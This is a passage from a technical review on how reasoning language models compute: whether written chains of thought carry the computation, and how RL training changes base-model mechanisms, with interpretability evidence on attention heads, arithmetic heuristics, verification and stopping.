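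The results were different on GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, where the probes and forced answers started near chance and improved gradually as the text progressed. For R1, the internal and written signs of an answer developed at almost the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the internal signs were further ahead of the text than for R1, but the gap was smaller than on MMLU.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the forced answers are more important evidence. The model produces these answers itself, and they show that it could already answer many MMLU questions when it had barely begun its written reasoning.

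Activations saved during written reasoning can lead a model to the correct answer even when that reasoning ends in a wrong one. Mehrafarin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B solve GSM8K problems with written reasoning, and saved the activations at each written token. They then asked the model to answer each problem directly, and patched in the saved activations from one token at one layer. For more than 99% of problems, at least one patch led to the correct answer. This included nearly all of the roughly 200 problems that Llama had got wrong in writing.

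That figure is less impressive than it looks, because each problem had many chances. A chain of 150 tokens in a model with 32 layers allows about 2,400 patches, and the average success rate for a patch was about 20% to 35%, depending on the layer. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the activations behind successful patches with random ones of the same size, 20.7% still gave the correct answer. So some problems would probably count as solved even with random patches.

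The patched model could also write up to 400 tokens before answering. Patches that led Llama to write out full reasoning succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those that produced only a final answer. Activations from the first quarter of the chain worked best when the model had room to write. Many successful patches thus seem to have transferred a useful start on the problem, or just a tendency to reason in writing, and the model then worked out the answer in new text.

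The experiment shows that a model can write a wrong answer even when it has what it needs to solve the problem. It provides much weaker evidence that the activations already contained a finished solution.

### When the text carries the computation

A model works out its answer in the written reasoning when it cannot get there in a single pass; otherwise, the text mostly accompanies an answer the model has already reached. This explains why R1's text was so much more important on GPQA-Diamond than on MMLU, and why one model may need the written reasoning for a question that another can answer without it. Boppana and colleagues found that the 671-billion-parameter R1 usually reached its MMLU answer almost at once. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues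 found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks.

As forward passes improve, more problems should move into the second group. GPT-6 Astra can solve some competition problems without writing anything. On those problems, its written reasoning is probably much less necessary than an earlier model's would be, although writing may still help it catch mistakes.

Within a single chain, the early text can also be needed to reach the answer, while much of the rest comes after the model has settled on it. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as a probe's confidence in the answer reached 80%, the model kept 97% of its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and used half as many tokens.

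For problems in the first group, these experiments add to the evidence against a pure extension reading, but they still cannot distinguish chaining from replacement.

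## Does reinforcement learning create new mechanisms or call on existing ones?

Comparing a reasoning model with its base model can help distinguish chaining from replacement. Some researchers try to reproduce the trained model's performance with the base model, and others look for the weights, features and attention heads that training changed. Even without these comparisons, the way RL assigns credit is a reason to expect longer chains.

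### One reward for the whole trace

In RL with verifiable rewards, let y be the trace that a model samples for a problem x, meaning its working and final answer together, and let R(x, y) be the checking program's reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The objective, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) give it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, is the average reward over the model's own samples. To raise that average, training moves the weights θ in the direction

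∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)]

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model writes the whole trace, and E is the average over sampled traces. That probability is a product with one factor per token, so its logarithm is a sum:

∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. This is the policy-gradient identity. Each term concerns the prediction of one token, and the same reward multiplies every term.

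DeepSeek's GRPO method replaces the raw reward with an advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a correct attempt has the same weight, even the tokens of a mistake that the model later corrected.

This signal can improve the computation within a single forward pass. If traces containing 47 × 8 = 376 succeed more often than those containing 47 × 8 = 366, training makes the pass that writes the product more accurate. Predictions also depend on activations at earlier positions, so training can improve what earlier passes store for later ones.

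Nothing in the reward signal favors skipping a written step, and the basic objective does not penalize length. When a successful trace writes the intermediate result 2820 before the answer 3196, the update makes the model more likely to write 2820 there. Training teaches a single forward pass to produce 3196 immediately only if the model sometimes answers correctly without written working. Suppose the model tries both routes equally often, and succeeds 2% of the time without working and 60% of the time with it. About 97% of the rewarded traces then contain working. Immediate answers become rarer, so the model gets even less training on them.

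A problem that the model never solves contributes nothing to training because, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, every advantage is zero if every attempt in a group fails. So if the model never gets a long calculation right in a single pass, it gets no direct signal for learning to do it that way, while written attempts at the same problem may succeed often enough to learn from.

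### When training leads to thinking

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, worked out the conditions under which model-free reinforcement learning produces thinking. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions that may earn rewards. Their "thought MDP" adds a thought state and thought actions. A thought action changes the thought state but not the outside world, and earns no reward. For a language model, the thought state is the reasoning generated so far, and thought actions are the tokens that the checking program ignores.

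The best possible policy provably never thinks in a model that multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ, below 1, for each step of delay. An agent that thinks for k steps and then acts earns only γ^k times what the same behaviour would have earned without the delay.

Thinking can still emerge on the way to that policy. Suppose the agent would normally act in state s with thought state τ, and a round of training makes it take a thought action instead, leading to thought state τ′. This can happen only if

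v(s, τ) < γ · v(s, τ′)

where v is the reward the agent can expect under its current policy. The agent must therefore already behave better after the thought than before it. In Hanna and Corrado's example, an agent stands in a row of ten positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Its starting policy moves left in one thought state and right in the other. After one round of improvement, it switches to the better thought state and then walks to the goal. After ten rounds, it walks right without thinking.

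A transformer may never reach that last stage. The proof assumes the policy can assign any action to any state, but a network of fixed depth cannot compute the right answer to every long serial problem in one pass. Writing out the steps can therefore remain its best policy. Language-model training also often uses no discount, and without one there is no pressure to reason for fewer steps.

To test whether language models meet the condition, Hanna and Corrado asked 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums written after the question. The partial sums helped every model. Accuracy rose from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 28.5% for Tulu-2-7B, which gained least. Hanna and Corrado supplied the correct partial sums, so the test doesn't show whether the models would write them on their own.

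In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model knew before RL. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve puzzles in arithmetic modulo 11, with unfamiliar symbols for the digits. Some puzzles asked for the result of a list of operations, which suits working forwards, and others asked for an unknown starting number, which suits working backwards. One version learned only the forward method, one only the backward method, and one a random mixture of the two. All three scored about 80% on puzzles with two to five steps.

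RL on puzzles with six to nine steps then took the mixed model to at least 95%, while the forward and backward models levelled off at about 60% and 50%. Most of the mixed model's gain came from matching each puzzle to the right method, and a smaller part came from making fewer mistakes within a method. No new method appeared. The experiment used a small model with two ready-made methods, which made selection easier to find, but it does show that selection alone can produce a large gain.

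### Switching an old mode back on

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode that use the same weights. In non-thinking mode, the prompt ends with an empty thinking block, so the model goes straight to its reply. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied RL to three of these models in non-thinking mode. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens as RL moved the reasoning normally done in the thinking block into the reply.

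To find out whether this was the old thinking mode or something new, Zhu and colleagues scaled the weight changes from RL by various factors. Accuracy peaked at 72%, below the 74% that the original model scored in thinking mode. At three times the original change, 51% of responses contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although the model had not opened one. The marker appeared near the end of the response, as it would in thinking mode.

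They also patched activations along the eight directions in each layer that best separate the two modes in the original model. Replacing the trained model's activations along these directions with the original model's values removed 75% of the gain. So in this model RL mostly called on abilities that were already there. But earlier training had taught Qwen3 to reason at length, so the result can't show where the thinking mode came from. To find that out, researchers need to compare base models with versions of them trained by RL.

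### Steering a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied nine such pairs. They tried to turn each base model into a reasoning model without changing its weights:

1. They collected the trained model's reasoning and averaged its activations over each sentence. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns, sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step.
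2. For each category, they fitted a steering vector in the base model. Adding this list of numbers to the activations about 37% of the way up the network pushes the base model towards the token that the trained model would write.
3. They let both models read the text as it grew. Where the two agreed on the next token, the hybrid used it. Where they disagreed, the trained model's activations selected a category, and the base model wrote the next token with that category's vector added.

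They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the trained model this hybrid closed. The table gives their results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models were trained by applying RL directly to base models, the R1-Distill models by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B by imitation first and then RL.

| Trained model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Gap closed |
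|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | SFT distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-8B | SFT distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| R1-Distill-14B | SFT distillation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
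| R1-Distill-32B | SFT distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three benchmarks, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for RL-trained models and 11% for distilled ones. The 11% seems to include QwQ-32B, since the four purely distilled models average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

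The fairest comparison is at 32 billion parameters, where the RL-trained and distilled models share a base model and gained similar amounts on MATH500 (35 and 37 points). Steering recovered four times as much of the RL gain as of the distillation gain. This is good evidence that the two kinds of training do different things, though Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be worse at capturing what distillation changes. It also supports the earlier caution that findings about distilled models may not apply to models trained only with RL.

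The hybrid's performance depended on which vectors were used. For two RL-trained models, random directions of the same size made the hybrid worse than the base model, and randomly chosen categories closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method.

The evidence for chaining is weaker in larger models. On MATH500, the hybrids closed nearly all of the gap for the two smallest RL-trained models but only 50% and 60% of it for the two largest, and the share declined in the same way on another set of competition problems. The experiment also limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, so it did not test the long chains that produce much of the gain in stronger reasoning models.

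### Borrowing one token in 25

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried a simpler reconstruction with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO, with no imitation training in between. At each step, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens given the text so far. If the tokens differed, they used the RL model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

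| How the text is produced | Accuracy | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| RL model's token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.32% | 100% |

The borrowed tokens made up only about 4% of the text, but they greatly increased its length because each one becomes part of the base model's context. Responses averaged 3,248 tokens from the base model, 6,217 with replacement and 6,504 from the RL model. The chaining reading predicts this. Given the right text, the base model can continue a solution for thousands of tokens, and at 96% of positions its most likely next token is the same as the RL model's. Identical predictions do not prove that identical circuits produced them, but they make it unlikely that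 RL replaced the base model's circuits wholesale.

"Alright" contains no mathematics, so it can only have made the base model use something the model had already learned. Zhang and colleagues cite work that traces such openings to the models' training data. Qwen3-4B-Base may therefore have seen long reasoning traces during pretraining, and RL may add less to it than to a base model trained on ordinary text.

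The RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Imitating this habit with a fixed rule that forced "Wait" into the base model's text reduced accuracy to 4.48%, perhaps because the rule interrupted reasoning that was going well. Such words were also a small part of what the RL model supplied. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, 75% of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary wording changes, and under 3% were openings, pauses or the prefix "Re".

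### Could the base model already solve the problem?

In 2025, researchers debated whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. The main measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. With a large k, pass@k measures the share of problems that a model can solve at all, even if it rarely does.

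Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models solve more problems than their base models when allowed only a few attempts per problem (small k), but that the base models overtake them after tens or hundreds of attempts. The pattern held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at k = 128. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. A distilled model stayed well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model find its existing reasoning paths more often, and that distillation can add new ones.

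They also found that base models gave the RL model's traces a high probability. This is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves because the check used only two AIME problems, with 16 traces each.

Other researchers objected that a model can reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only when the reasoning is also correct, and reports an RL advantage at every k. But lucky guesses cannot explain all of the base models' successes. Yue and colleagues read the traces for the 25 hardest school word problems that their base model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They could check only a handful of competition problems, where the dispute matters more.

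Later work suggests that the result depends on the training. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current RL mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve, but cites other work reporting large expansions in areas where the base model had little training. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. When they first taught the model a few of a stronger model's solutions to problems at the edge of its ability, RL raised pass@256 to 9.8 points above the base models. This fits the zero-advantage problem, since the borrowed solutions gave RL some successes to reinforce, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that RL can expand a model's range unaided.

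RL can also combine known steps into longer procedures. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a model that had learned chains of three functions was tested on chains of four. RL on single functions raised its accuracy from 4.8% to 14.8%, while the same amount of RL on three-function chains raised it to 42.6%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising a single skill barely helped with long sequences of it, while practising sequences improved both the single skill and the sequences. Such longer procedures are what the chaining reading describes, though whether to call them new abilities is partly a matter of definition.

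Pass@k cannot separate chaining from extension, because a model with less accurate forward passes can still succeed by chance if it has enough attempts. Suppose a problem takes 500 steps, and errors are independent and never corrected. A base model that is 99% accurate per step succeeds on 0.7% of attempts, but has a more than 80% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. A trained model that is 99.9% accurate per step succeeds on 61% of attempts. Its forward passes make a tenth as many errors, but at k = 256 the base model would appear to have most of the same ability.

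Zhang and colleagues reproduced the crossover that Yue and colleagues had found, but their replacement method did better than either model alone:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Replacement at disagreements | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The hybrid's lead over the RL model at k = 256 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points. Its lead over the base model is less certain (−0.3 to 10.7). The hybrid also uses more compute per attempt because both models run at every token. Even so, the RL model's choices seem to help on some problems that the RL model alone fails to solve in 256 attempts. The RL model produces only 3.2 different openings in 16 responses, compared with 9.7 for the hybrid and 15.6 for the base model, so lost variety may explain part of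 the crossover.

RL also does not simply make the base model's most likely traces more likely. Zhang and colleagues tested a sampling method that does this without training. It recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain on MATH-500 for three pairs of models and gave no consistent gain on AIME.

### Weights, features and attention heads

RL changes fewer of a model's weights than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate examples. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. RL left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for SFT. RL also disturbed the main directions of the weight matrices less than SFT did.

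Part of this contrast comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in a format with only two or three significant digits, so very small changes disappear. With a higher learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity in *The Path Not Taken* vanished. The number of changed weights is also a poor measure of how much the computation changed, because a small adjustment can switch a model from one way of working to another.

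In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen base models on the same data, once with RL and once with SFT. They used a crosscoder, which describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features, to find the features that belong mainly to one model. Under both methods, the base and trained models still shared most features. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training. SFT also damaged unrelated abilities. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of everyday knowledge fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, but only to 76.1% after RL.

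Shi and colleagues also identified a small set of features that were more active in the RL model on problems that only it could solve. Switching them off made the RL model worse on a range of tasks, and amplifying them made the base model better. This supports the view that RL strengthens features the base model already has. But a crosscoder compares what the activations represent, and two models can represent the same thing while computing it with different attention heads.

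Evidence about the heads supports the same conclusion but is less reliable. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared circuits before and after training. SFT and distillation added many heads that stayed in the circuit. About two-thirds of the base model's heads remained after distillation, so even distillation seems to add heads more than replace them. With GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit during training, and few new ones remained at the end. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that under RL, most layers of a 3-billion-parameter model kept more of their original circuit's heads than they lost, while SFT removed heads in every layer.

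It is unclear how much the emergent heads contribute to reasoning. When Park and colleagues disabled some of them, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters solved one fewer of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, but one with 7 billion parameters solved four more. They had found the circuits by contrasting typical openings, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" from a reasoning model and "To determine the" from its base. Some of the heads may therefore control the style of the opening without doing any of the mathematics. That style can still affect accuracy, as "Alright" did.

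### How much the trained model still supplies

Both reconstructions ran the trained model at every token, so it is hard to tell how much of the skill belonged to the base model. Venhoff and colleagues steered only 5% to 12% of tokens in the RL-trained pairs, and argue that this carries too little information to determine an answer. That argument is weak, because choosing among 15 vectors at 50 places in a thousand-token solution can convey nearly 200 bits, and specifying a three-digit answer takes only 10. The trained model also influenced how strongly each vector acted, because the network that set the strength had learned from that model's predictions.

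The trained model's contribution is easier to see in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the 38 successful responses contained an average of about 240 tokens borrowed from the trained model that changed the text. About five of these per response were numbers. In some cases the new number corrected a value that broke a condition of the problem, so the trained model's forward pass had done some of the mathematics.

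The two experiments also suggest different accounts of what RL teaches. Venhoff and colleagues emphasise learning when to use a mechanism. But Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's confidence already indicates where RL changes its predictions most, and that the hard part is choosing the right token there. With the same opening, using the base model's top choice wherever it disagreed with the RL model gave only about half of the RL gain.

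Choosing the next step is also a computation in a forward pass. It may be one of the most valuable, since in resampling experiments, sentences that plan or reconsider affected the answer more than sentences that calculate. RL could therefore improve the circuits that choose the next step while barely changing those for arithmetic and recall. Chaining would then describe how the model carries out the steps, and extension would describe how it selects them.

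The models in these experiments are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters in one study and 8 billion in the other, and nearly all are from the Qwen family. Frontier developers use far more RL, which could strengthen forward passes in ways that a short training run does not. DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero would allow a much larger test, because both are public and they differ only in RL training.

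## What do the forward passes do while the model is reasoning in text?

RL may improve the circuits that select a model's next step more than those that carry it out. To test this, researchers need to know what the forward passes do during reasoning. Suppose a model has written 47 × 60 = 2820 and 47 × 8 = 376 and is about to write the total. The next few passes have to find both partial products in the text, add them, and track whether any products are left to calculate. After the model writes 3196, a pass has to determine whether it checks the result, tries another method or stops. Interpretability researchers have found components for most of these jobs, but usually in small models and for one job at a time.

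### Fetching earlier results

Attention heads retrieve intermediate results from the text the model has already written. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Cabannes and colleagues that identified "iteration heads", which retrieve the latest result. In a counting task, for example, such a head attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". The text then carries information from one step to the next, as the hidden state does in a recurrent network.

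In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found heads with a similar function in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These models write out their reasoning and then a separate worked answer. Certain heads in the middle layers attend to the start of the reasoning when the answer begins, then to later parts as the answer proceeds. Their attention often stops advancing near a word such as "wait", where the reasoning turns from solving to checking. Few of these heads are among the top induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, or the top retrieval heads, which look up information in long prompts.

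One of the heads helped to explain a mistake. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r), which is 6r² − 4r − 24, but it dropped the −24 after writing "C is 0". At those words, the head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. The model had apparently confused the constant with the cubic term, which had cancelled. This reading is plausible, but it is based on a single example, and attention to a phrase does not prove that the phrase caused the mistake.

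Zhang and colleagues therefore also used activation patching on pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does. They copied the activations at the answer word, near the end of the reasoning about one shape, into the run about the other. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch of answer, the shift reached about 0.5. They call this highly effective, but if the model was equally confident in both original runs, a shift of 0.5 would leave it roughly undecided.

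The layers where patching worked are more informative than the size of the effect. Patching the word in the reasoning worked only up to the middle layers, which is about where patching the position just before the final answer began to work. Heads in those layers probably move the value from the word to that position. But the patched phrase already stated the conclusion, so the experiment shows only how a model copies a result that is already in the text.

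### Arithmetic by many partial rules

The pass that writes 376 seems to combine many simple rules rather than follow the school method or any other single procedure. In 2025, Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Neurons in the middle and later layers each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, a result with a certain remainder, a particular pattern of digits, or two equal operands. An active neuron raises the scores of the numbers that fit its pattern, and the model writes the number with the highest total.

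For 47 × 8, one neuron might favour results between 350 and 400, another results that end in 6, and a third multiples of 8. Many numbers fit each pattern, but only 376 fits all three. Real neurons are less tidy, and many contribute to each answer. If several misfire, the model can produce a wrong number that fits most of the patterns, such as 366.

This account fits the separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds described earlier. In a small follow-up on Llama 3 8B, *Modular Arithmetic* found that heuristic neurons usually belonged to the circuit for the matching digit. For example, a neuron for even results was in the units circuit, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit.

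In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether a model uses the same neurons for a calculation when its format changes. They gave Llama-3-8B the same calculations as bare expressions, Python code and word problems. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, then selected those that ranked highly in all three. When they fixed all late-layer neurons at their average values except about 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right answer in addition and subtraction. Multiplication needed more neurons. Disabling the shared neurons did much more damage than disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

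Some calculations came out right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit that sometimes ends up in the wrong state. The result is weaker evidence about what causes the errors. The answer is already readable in the activations by layer 19, so copying late-layer activations from a correct run is close to inserting the answer itself. The original fault could lie in earlier layers or in the attention heads.

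No study has tested whether the same heuristics serve each written step of a calculation such as 47 × 68. Naganna and colleagues used prompts without written steps, and every answer was a single token below 1,000. The step 47 × 8 = 376 has an answer of that kind, but the other two results, 2820 and 3196, each take at least two tokens. If the same neurons multiply 47 by 8 in an expression, a word problem and a line of code, they probably do so in a line of reasoning too. Reuse is less certain for the final addition, where the forward passes also have to handle carries between tokens.

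The neurons' reliability may depend on how the step is written. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of products right in Python code, 75.4% as bare expressions and 65.3% in word problems. A chain of thought could therefore make a multiplication more accurate by restating it in a format the model handles well, without changing the circuit.

Researchers could probably test directly whether a model uses the same heuristics for arithmetic inside a written solution as it does for a standalone problem. They could find the neurons that matter for "47 × 8 =" on its own, then disable them where the same multiplication appears in a solution. If the model then failed to produce 376, but still produced it when researchers disabled other neurons instead, the step would depend on the same heuristics. Repeating the test on a base model and its RL-trained successor would show whether training had changed those heuristics.

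### Keeping track of the problem

Pan and colleagues also describe neurons that track a model's progress through a problem. In one study of state-tracking tasks, particular feed-forward neurons in the later layers corresponded to particular states, and the model kept updating the state correctly even when some written steps were noisy or missing. Rai and Yao found neurons in Llama-2 that held partial results, such as the carry in an addition.

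In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) followed such values through a whole chain. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning nested logical expressions with up to 31 operations, such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)), and had it write each operation's result in order. On the largest expressions, the model got 99.2% of the final answers right. When it had to answer immediately, it got 59% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

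At fixed points in the text, Chun and colleagues compared activations from problems where a given operation was true with activations from problems where it was false. They measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the two groups, using

α = 2 / N*

where N* is the number of dimensions that a random projection must keep for the groups to remain separable. A high α means that a few dimensions are enough.

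The value of α for an operation rose just before the model wrote the result, then fell almost to its starting level. It rose again, less sharply, when a later operation needed that result. The information was still present in between, since a trained classifier could read it with more than 90% accuracy during the next two operations. Chun and colleagues suggest that the model makes a value easy to use when a calculation needs it, then compresses it to make room for the next one.

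A second peak could mean that the model was about to write the old value again. To rule this out, Chun and colleagues had the model put asterisks where it would normally restate the inputs to an operation. The peaks for those inputs remained, so the passes were probably retrieving the values to calculate with them.

The direction in activation space that separated true from false was nearly the same for the left-hand input of every operation, and likewise for the right-hand input. This is the closest existing evidence on the question about 47 × 68, and it suggests that the model applies the same local rule at each step. But the task was logic rather than multiplication, and the direction for an operation's own result changed from one operation to the next. The study also didn't test whether the model relies on these directions, because it only observed activations.

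### Choosing what to write next

The component-level evidence is weakest on how the model chooses its next step, even though resampling suggests that sentences that plan or reconsider influence the answer most. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) reports that when a small distilled model begins a step with "Wait", the step reflects on earlier work more than 90% of the time. Language models labelled the steps and could see the word "Wait", which may have inflated the figure. The finding also covers only the model's text, and the components that lead it to write "Wait" remain unknown.

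Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, found separate features for different parts of a solution. One was most active on phrases such as "first step", another on "Therefore" in summaries, and a third during explicit calculations such as 0.25 × 80. The features were also active at different stages of the solution. This indicates that the model represents planning and calculation differently, but it doesn't show how the model picks one plan over another.

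The steering vectors of Venhoff and colleagues come closer to a causal account, because adding one makes a base model more likely to take a particular kind of reasoning step. But researchers can't tell from this effect which heads and neurons normally produce that direction.

### Checking a result

Researchers better understand how a model checks its work, at least in a simple case. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model tries 40 − 14 + 20 = 46 and writes "(not 28)". It keeps trying until it finds 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 and writes "(this works)". RL had made the layout of the model's reasoning so regular that the researchers knew which forward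 pass produced each verdict.

When the model had found a correct combination, 33 of its 576 attention heads each gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Almost all of these heads were in the first 22 of the model's 36 layers. In later layers, certain feed-forward neurons promoted words such as "success". Disabling these neurons made the model less confident, but it still recognised correct solutions. It no longer recognised them when as few as three of the heads were disabled. The heads therefore seem to bring in the target for comparison, while the neurons help turn the outcome into words. Disabling other small sets of heads had the same effect, so the three are probably part of a larger circuit.

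Lee and colleagues found similar components in the base model before RL and in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. This supports the chaining reading, since RL seems to have trained the model to regularly use a comparison that the base model could already perform. But Countdown makes checking unusually easy, because the prompt contains the number that a correct solution must equal. A model checking 2820 + 376 = 3196 has no such target and must redo the sum or test some property of it.

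*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that a reasoning model's activations indicate whether an intermediate answer is correct, and that this signal is weaker in models without reasoning training. Reasoning training may have strengthened the signal, but the models also differ in their other training. The reasoning models did not use the signal efficiently and often kept reasoning after reaching a correct answer.

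### Deciding to stop

A reasoning model ends its reasoning by writing a special marker, and the answer follows. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, show that inserting the marker early often fails to make the model answer immediately, so the marker alone does not control the change. They tested two methods that insert it once the model seems to have settled on an answer. QwQ-32B later wrote a second marker of its own in 34% of cases with one method and 23% with the other, averaged over five benchmarks. The rates were 16% and 28% for a 14-billion-parameter distilled model, but below 3% for Qwen3-14B.

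The text before the second marker was mostly more reasoning. With one of the methods, when the distilled model wrote a second marker on AIME problems, it typically wrote about 4,700 tokens before it, including "Wait" 22 times. It then wrote about 460 tokens of answer, with no "Wait". On MATH-500, the model wrote a second marker in about 40% of cases when the inserted marker cut off at least nine-tenths of the reasoning, and never when it had ended its reasoning by itself.

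Koh and colleagues suspected that later passes paid too little attention to the inserted marker. To test this, they added a constant to every head's attention score for the marker. Among the MATH-500 problems where the distilled model had resumed reasoning, the share with a second marker fell from 100% to 19%. Boosting attention to nearby tokens did not have this effect, so the marker helps to end the reasoning. But accuracy on those problems also fell, from 92% to 80%, which suggests that some of the extra reasoning was useful.

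Later passes process the unfinished argument as well as the marker, and the model may keep reasoning because the problem still appears unsolved. Stopping would then depend on the same information the model uses to track the problem and check the result. The experiment changed every head in every layer at once, so it cannot identify a stopping circuit.

### Shortcuts and direct answers

A pass can do several of these jobs in parallel, and it can also bypass the written steps. In the 2024 study of parallel routes mentioned earlier, which predates the first reasoning models, Dutta and colleagues examined a Llama-2 model answering multi-step questions about categories and their members. On the step-by-step route, heads in the early layers moved information between related categories.

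The circuit behind a written step is harder to find when the model computes that step by several routes in parallel. In 47 × 68, for example, a model could get the final 6 of 3196 from 7 × 8 in the question and the leading digits from the partial products. Patching one route might change only some of the digits, or none if another route compensated.

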